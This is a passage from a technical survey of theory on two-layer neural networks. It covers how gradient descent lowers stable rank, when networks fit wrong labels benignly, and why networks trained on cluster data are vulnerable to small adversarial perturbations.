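Frei and colleagues first trained a network of 512 smoothed leaky ReLU units, with γ = 0.1, on 100 examples from two Gaussian clusters with 15% of the labels flipped. The stable rank of the weight matrix fell faster in higher dimensions and from smaller starting weights. With a large step size, most of the drop happened in the first step. These data are much less orthogonal than the theorem requires, so the stable rank also falls in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

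They then trained networks of 512 ordinary ReLU units on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this time training both layers and including biases. The lowest stable rank in a million steps was 74.0 with the default initialization and 3.25 when the first-layer weights started 50 times smaller. Training and test accuracy were nearly the same in both cases, so the accuracy of these networks did not depend on a very low rank. With the smaller starting weights, the rank began to rise again when a gap appeared between training and test accuracy.

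The rank bound of 2 also depends on the data being nearly orthogonal. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer convolutional networks on images made of patches. Some patches contain one of K patterns belonging to the image's class, and the rest are background noise. After enough training, the stable rank of the filters is close to 2K, the total number of patterns in the two classes, even when noise makes the stable rank of the data far higher.

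### Fitting wrong labels harmlessly

A preference for linear boundaries helps when the best classifier is linear. In the simplest case, the data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, with labels +1 and −1. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (first released in February 2022), Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) proved that benign overfitting can occur on such data, meaning that a network can fit wrong labels and still predict nearly as well as possible.

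Each example is its cluster's centre plus noise with independent coordinates of roughly unit size. An adversary may flip a fraction η of the labels. The network again has smoothed leaky ReLU units and fixed output weights, and it can have any width. With C again a large constant and δ the allowed probability of failure, the assumptions are these:

- The dimension d is at least C times the larger of n‖μ‖² and n² log(n/δ).
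- The squared length of the centre, ‖μ‖², is at least C log(n/δ).
- The number of examples n is at least C log(1/δ), and the noise rate η is at most 1/C.
- The step size is at most of order 1/d², and the starting weights are small enough for the first step to dominate them.

Gradient descent then classifies every training example according to its given label, right or wrong, and can bring the training loss as close to zero as desired. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error on new noisy data is at most

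η + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

If the labels are flipped at random, no method can improve on this bound except in the constants.

A calculation with the linear classifier whose weight vector is Σ_i y_i x_i explains the exponent. Let n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖ = 40, with 15 wrong labels and standard Gaussian noise. When the classifier is applied to a mislabelled training example, the example's own term contributes its squared length, about 1,000,000, in favour of the wrong label. The centres of the other examples contribute about 114,000 against it, so the classifier fits the wrong label.

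A new example has no such term. The 85 correct labels outweigh the 15 wrong ones by 70, adding 70 × 1,600 = 112,000 in favour of the right answer. The noise from all the training examples adds a random amount with a standard deviation of only about √(nd) = 10,000, so an error would require noise about eleven standard deviations from its mean. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to n‖μ‖⁴/d, the quantity in the theorem's exponent.

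### The loss ratio bound

The calculation gives every example equal weight, but gradient descent weights each example by the slope of its loss. On the tight XOR clusters, mislabelled examples can therefore gain influence late in training, so the XOR proof covers only the earlier part of training.

Frei and colleagues show that near-orthogonality prevents this on the two opposed clusters. The ratio of the largest to the smallest loss slope in the training set stays below a constant, however long training lasts. They call this the loss ratio bound, and it extends a technique that Chatterji and Long developed for linear classifiers.

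The bound holds because each step changes an example's margin mainly through that example's own gradient. An example with an unusually large slope therefore gains more margin than the others, and its slope falls relative to theirs. On the tight XOR clusters, by contrast, a mislabelled example shares nearly all of its gradient with its correctly labelled neighbours, which push its margin down.

Because the ratio is bounded, a small enough minority of wrong labels cannot outweigh the correct ones. The constant is again large, at least 1,600 for γ = 0.1, so the proof covers only noise rates far below the 15% used in the two-cluster experiments of October 2022. In those experiments, the networks fitted every training label and still reached the optimal test accuracy of 85%.

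In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) derive benign overfitting from the KKT conditions that gradient flow satisfies in the limit, instead of following training step by step. On nearly orthogonal data, these conditions make the network behave like a nearly uniform average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The argument covers variants of the two-cluster data and some distributions for which benign overfitting was not previously known.

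### When the linear boundary fails

The same preference can make the classifier fail on XOR clusters. Frei and colleagues consider Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction and centres of length about d^β, with β below ½, so the noise, whose length is about √d, is much longer than the centres. If d is much larger than both n² and n^(1/(1−2β)), the examples are nearly orthogonal and Theorem 3.2 applies. Gradient flow then fits all the training labels but converges to a linear boundary, which has a test error of 50% on XOR data.

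This does not contradict the earlier theorems in which networks learn XOR, because their assumptions differ:

| Result | Noise compared with centres | Activation | Length of training | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Feature Amplification* | Much shorter | ReLU | 1 + 1/(4α) steps | Error close to the noise rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Much longer | ReLU | Up to √n steps | Almost no errors against true labels |
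| Frei and colleagues, October 2022 | Much longer | Leaky ReLU | Limit of gradient flow | 50% error |

In the first setting, two examples from the same cluster have an inner product close to their squared length. The data are therefore far from orthogonal, however large d is, so Theorem 3.2 does not apply.

Xu and colleagues studied nearly orthogonal data, so the explanation there must be the activation, the length of training or both. A leaky network might learn the XOR pattern for a while before it settles on a linear boundary, but none of these theorems establishes whether it does. They also don't establish whether an ordinary ReLU network keeps what it has learned or eventually loses it.

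### Ordinary activations and fewer dimensions

Later papers relaxed the two main restrictions, which were that the activation be smoothed and that the dimension be of order n² or more. According to Hashimoto (2025), in *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent*, Kou, Chen and Gu obtained results for both ordinary ReLU and leaky ReLU networks that are similar to the stable rank bound. Their analysis still assumes nearly orthogonal data, as well as equal numbers of positive and negative units.

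Hashimoto proves that gradient descent on an ordinary leaky ReLU network converges in direction with the exponential loss and a fixed step size. The limit has the same form as in Theorem 3.2, with one weight vector for all positive units, one for all negative units and a linear boundary. The result also covers two opposed clusters whose centres are so far from the origin that the examples are no longer nearly orthogonal. It depends on all units settling into a fixed pattern of responses after the first step, which can happen either because the centres are far from the origin or because the examples are nearly orthogonal.

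When the noise is equally large in every direction, Hashimoto's error bound changes form where n‖μ‖² is about d. Below that point, the bound is exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/d) for a constant c, as in the 2022 theorem. Above it, the bound is exp(−c‖μ‖²), and more examples no longer improve it. His data contain no wrong labels, however, so the network overfits only the noise in the inputs.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues allow wrong labels in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024), and they need the dimension d to be only a constant times the number of examples n. They use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is exactly zero once an example's margin reaches 1, so training ends after finitely many steps. Their proof relies on the noise vectors as a group being far from linearly dependent, rather than on every pair of examples being nearly orthogonal. The final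 weights are then within a constant factor of the smallest that could fit the data with a linear classifier, which is enough to bound the error.

Let k be the number of wrong labels, at most a small fraction of n, and let s be the share of an example's squared length that comes from its cluster centre. If s is at least a constant divided by k, the error against true labels is at most exp(−cγ²d/k). If s is below a constant divided by d, the network still fits all the training labels, but its error is at least 1/8. Karhadkar and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the form exp(−c′d/(γk)), so the error does not tend to zero as n grows if d is proportional to n and a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. A dimension of order n is enough for small errors only if d/k is large.

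All of these results rely on data that a linear classifier can fit, including the wrong labels. In their benign overfitting paper, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett asked whether a network with enough parameters could overfit harmlessly when there are more examples than dimensions. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, show that ordinary ReLU networks can. They train the network by gradient flow on inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of fixed dimension. As the number of examples grows, the training error goes to zero and the test error approaches the lowest possible.

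The result depends on a special initialization. Alongside units with Gaussian weights, Park and colleagues add units that are initially active only on small caps of the sphere, which shrink as n grows. The trained network approximates a smooth fit to the data plus narrow spikes that correct the remaining errors at the training points. In high dimensions, the network can use each example's own noise direction to fit a wrong label without affecting other inputs, but in a fixed dimension the initialization has to make this possible.

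## Why training that generalizes well can leave a network easy to fool

A network with low test error can still be fooled by an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a correctly classified input that is chosen to flip the network's answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks are extremely vulnerable to such changes, and theorists still disagree about why. Bartlett, Sébastien Bubeck and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri proved in 2021 that networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations, but the weights of a trained network are not random.

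In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) describe a family of data on which training by gradient flow leads to networks that generalize well but are easy to fool, even though much more robust networks of the same kind exist.

### The data and the three theorems

The data fall into k equally likely clusters in d dimensions. Each centre has length √d, and all examples in a cluster share one label, so there are no wrong labels to fit. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. Since σ can be as large as 1, the noise in an example can be about as long as the centre. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different centres, the main assumption is roughly

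k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ d/10.

Up to logarithmic factors, this assumption allows about √d clusters when σ = 1 and the centres point in random directions, and about d clusters when the centres are exactly orthogonal and σ = 1/√d. It also makes the data linearly separable, although Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results extend to many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work.

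Only the centres have to be nearly orthogonal, not the examples, so the theorem that gave leaky ReLU networks a linear boundary does not apply. The network here uses the ordinary ReLU, and gradient flow trains both layers as well as a bias b_j for each hidden unit. By the direction theorem, a network that reaches a low enough loss converges in direction to a KKT point. The three main results are these:

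- **Generalization.** If n is at least k ln²d, then with high probability every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly, whatever the width. (There is also an upper limit on n, which grows faster than any power of d.) Any method needs at least one example from each cluster, so only the logarithmic factors could improve.
- **A robust network exists.** Some network with k hidden units classifies nearly all examples correctly, and flipping its answer takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.
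- **Training does not find it.** Suppose each label has at least a share c of the clusters. With high probability, at every KKT point, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k)/c flips the answer on nearly all new examples.

Clusters with opposite labels are only a distance of order √d apart, so no classifier can resist perturbations of larger order. With c fixed, KKT points fall further short of this limit as k grows.

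The perturbation in the third result always lies along the same direction,

u = y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k,

where μ_q is the centre of cluster q and y_q its label. An attacker subtracts a multiple of u from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to inputs labelled −1. This requires no knowledge of the network's weights, and one perturbation works on nearly all inputs and on every network that gradient flow might reach. Experimenters had already observed both effects in practice, under the names universal and transferable perturbations.

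Making the network wider does not prevent this either, because the third result holds at any width. Bubeck and co-authors had proved, under certain assumptions, that a network needs many parameters to fit its data without its output changing sharply between nearby inputs. But having enough parameters does not ensure that training finds such a fit.

### An example with 1,600 clusters

Let d = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.001, and take 1,600 clusters with orthogonal centres, half with each label. These numbers satisfy the assumption. Each centre has length 1,000, each example lies at a distance of about 1 from its centre, and any two centres are about 1,414 apart. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example would resist any perturbation shorter than about 700.

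The linear classifier with weight vector u/d outputs 1 at a positive centre, because only that centre's own term contributes. The weight vector has length √(k/d) = 0.04, so moving the input in the direction opposite to u lowers the output by 0.04 per unit of distance. The output reaches zero after a move of just 25. This move shifts the input by only 0.625 along each cluster direction, but the classifier adds up all 1,600 shifts, and their sum equals the length of the centre.

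The robust network of Frei and colleagues gives each cluster its own hidden unit, with input weights 4μ_q/d, a bias of −2 and an output weight equal to the cluster's label. At the centre of its own cluster, a unit receives 4 − 2 = 2. At every other centre it receives −2 and outputs zero. An input at a centre must therefore move 500 along its own cluster direction before the network's output reaches zero. To change the output's sign, the input must also activate a unit with the other label, which takes a move of about 707, halfway to a centre with that label. The theorem guarantees only 125 because its proof uses looser bounds that also cover noisier data.

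This construction depends on the negative bias. Without it, all 800 units of the opposite label would respond to even the slightest shift in their directions, and a move of about 35 would bring the output to zero.

### Why KKT points respond to every cluster at once

When training includes biases, the KKT conditions add a formula for each bias to the earlier one for the weights:

b_j = a_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij.

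This is the sum that gives w_j, with the same multipliers λ_i and slopes s_ij, but without the inputs x_i. The bias behaves like the weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, while the inputs have squared lengths of at least about d. The bias is therefore unlikely to be large enough to switch a unit off. In the example, a positive unit that gives equal weight to all 800 positive clusters has a positive bias of only about 0.0008 times its response at each centre.

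The proof measures how strongly the network relies on each cluster. This strength is the sum of λ_i a_j² s_ij over the cluster's training examples and all units with the same sign as the cluster. The margin conditions keep every cluster's strength between roughly 0.3/d and 1.3/d, much as they bounded single multipliers in the leaky ReLU proof.

These bounds explain why the network generalizes. A new example has an inner product of about d with the training examples in its own cluster and a much smaller one with those in other clusters. In the proof, its own cluster adds at least 0.27 to the output in favour of the right label, and the other clusters together subtract at most 0.25.

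The same bounds imply that the network is fragile. Its output on a typical new example is at most 2 in absolute value. For an example labelled +1, moving against u lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative unit. The first part of the move activates all the negative units. After that, all the negative clusters together lower the output by at least a constant times c√(k/d) per unit of distance, so the output drops below −1 after a move of order √(d/k)/c.

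The theorem's bound on the perturbation needed to fool a trained network is of the same order as the linear classifier's, but has a larger constant. In the example with 1,600 clusters, the formulas in the proof give a perturbation of about 560. That is 22 times what the linear classifier needs and well above the 125 that the robust network is guaranteed to withstand. The theorems establish a gap between the trained and robust networks only when k, the number of clusters, is larger.

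### From training examples to new ones

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had proved a similar result for training examples that are themselves nearly orthogonal. Robust networks exist for such data, yet at every KKT point a small perturbation flips the network's prediction on every training example. As in the later theorem, the result holds for any starting weights, and the same perturbation works for every network that gradient flow might reach.

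That theorem covered only the training set, but robustness usually matters most on new inputs. It also required near-orthogonality, and therefore n below d, so the fragility might have resulted from having so many dimensions and so few examples. The 2023 theorem covers new inputs and allows n to be much larger than d. It also includes the earlier theorem as a limiting case, because as σ goes to zero, each cluster shrinks to a point and the training set then includes every possible input.

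The extension needed a different proof. When the examples are nearly orthogonal, each has a margin of exactly 1 at a KKT point. In a cluster, some examples can have margins above 1 and multipliers of zero, so the later proof uses sums over whole clusters.

### What training finds in finite time

The theorem covers every KKT point but does not identify the one that training approaches. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that when a network starts from very small weights, all the important positive units end up pointing along the average of the positive centres, and all the important negative units along the average of the negative centres. In the 1,600-cluster example, such a network's classification would flip after a move of 25, the same distance as for the linear classifier. They trained a network of 2,000 units without biases on ten clusters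 in 1,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched their conjecture.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights, exactly orthogonal centres and σ = 1. They showed that ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights brings each unit's weights close to a multiple of the sum of the centres with its label after on the order of 1/α steps, where α is the step size. The network then classifies new examples with nearly perfect accuracy, but its accuracy falls to nearly zero under perturbations of order √(d/k).

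This supports the theorem of Frei and colleagues and shows that the fragility can appear long before training nears its limit. The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is on the order of ten billion dimensions, but Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in simulations with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

Results for finite training matter because training may be unable to reach its limit in practice. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a case in which the limit is as robust as possible. The network has two ReLU units, and the training data are the points −1 and +1 on a line, each labelled with its own sign. Once the loss is low enough, gradient flow moves the decision boundary towards 0, which is as far as it can be from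 both points. This doesn't contradict the cluster theorem, because two opposite points on a line are far from orthogonal.

Gradient descent with a constant step size approaches the same boundary, but for almost all starting weights the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows logarithmically. With a standard random initialization, the numerator ends up with an absolute value of at least 1 in about 10% of the runs that fit both points. In those runs, the denominator must reach at least 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of 0, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps at the experiments' step size of 0.05.

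### Finer labels

If averaging over clusters makes a network fragile, training with labels that distinguish the clusters might make it more robust. Li and colleagues tested this by labelling each example with its cluster instead of +1 or −1. Their network has k outputs, each with its own hidden units, and a softmax converts the outputs into probabilities. They get a binary answer by subtracting the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones.

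Gradient descent now aligns each output's units with the centre of the corresponding cluster, and the binary classifier resists perturbations of order √d. The softmax acts much like the negative bias in the robust construction, because it lets the largest output dominate many small ones.

The finer labels alone do not guarantee this. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly and has nearly zero loss, but its units also include the sum of all centres with the same binary label. A perturbation of order √(d/k) fools it. Gradient descent does not reach this network, so here its implicit bias favours robustness. The 2023 theorem does not apply here because it assumes that training uses only two labels.

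The benefit also appeared on real images. Li and colleagues trained deep networks either on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or on the same classes merged into two groups, and then attacked both kinds of network on the two-group task. The networks trained on ten classes were more robust. The same was true for handwritten digits, where the two-group task was to tell odd from even.

### A different activation

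Min and Vidal keep the two labels and change the activation instead. In place of the ReLU, their hidden units compute

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, the response is the ReLU's response times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and x, so a larger p makes a unit respond much less to inputs not closely aligned with w.

This changes which direction a unit learns early in training, while all the weights are small. With the ReLU, all the positive clusters that activate a positive unit pull on it equally, so it moves towards their average. When p is 3 or more, the best-aligned cluster pulls hardest, and the unit tends to turn towards that cluster's centre alone.

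The higher power also removes the need for a negative bias. Suppose each cluster in the 1,600-cluster example has its own unit with p = 3, and the inputs are rescaled so that the centres have length 1. The move that fooled the linear classifier now has length 0.025 and shifts the input by 0.000625 along each cluster direction. Each of the 800 opposing units responds with the cube of that shift, so together they add about 0.0000002. The output at a positive centre falls by only about 0.2%.

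In 2024 this was a conjecture about training, backed by a partial analysis and experiments. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved it for p above 2. (GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the kind of cluster data studied here.) For tight clusters, gradient flow reaches a network that resists perturbations of nearly √2/2 times the length of a centre, or about 707 in the example. They also prove that no classifier can do better, since at that radius an attacker can fool any classifier on at least a fraction of inputs equal to the fraction of clusters with the rarer label.

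The proof uses the squared loss and covers a finite period of training rather than the limit. It also requires that, for each cluster, some unit with the matching sign starts out clearly closer in angle to that cluster's centre than to the other centres with the same label. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not satisfy this condition, although in experiments they still led to the robust classifier. Min and Vidal also tested other changes to the network, but on data with 20 clusters, a four-layer ReLU network and a network with tanh activations were both still far from the best possible robustness.

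This does not contradict the theorem of Frei and colleagues, whose proof depends on the ReLU having a slope of exactly 0 or 1 away from its corner. The new network is still homogeneous, so the logistic loss still favours large margins, but its maximum-margin problem is different and can have different solutions.

It is less clear why the new activation helps on real data. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using Adam and starting weights of ordinary size, robustness improved as p increased. The theory would suggest that the hidden units learn individual digits, but they did not. The hidden layer's responses had a much higher stable rank than in a ReLU network, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this greater variety accounts for the improvement.
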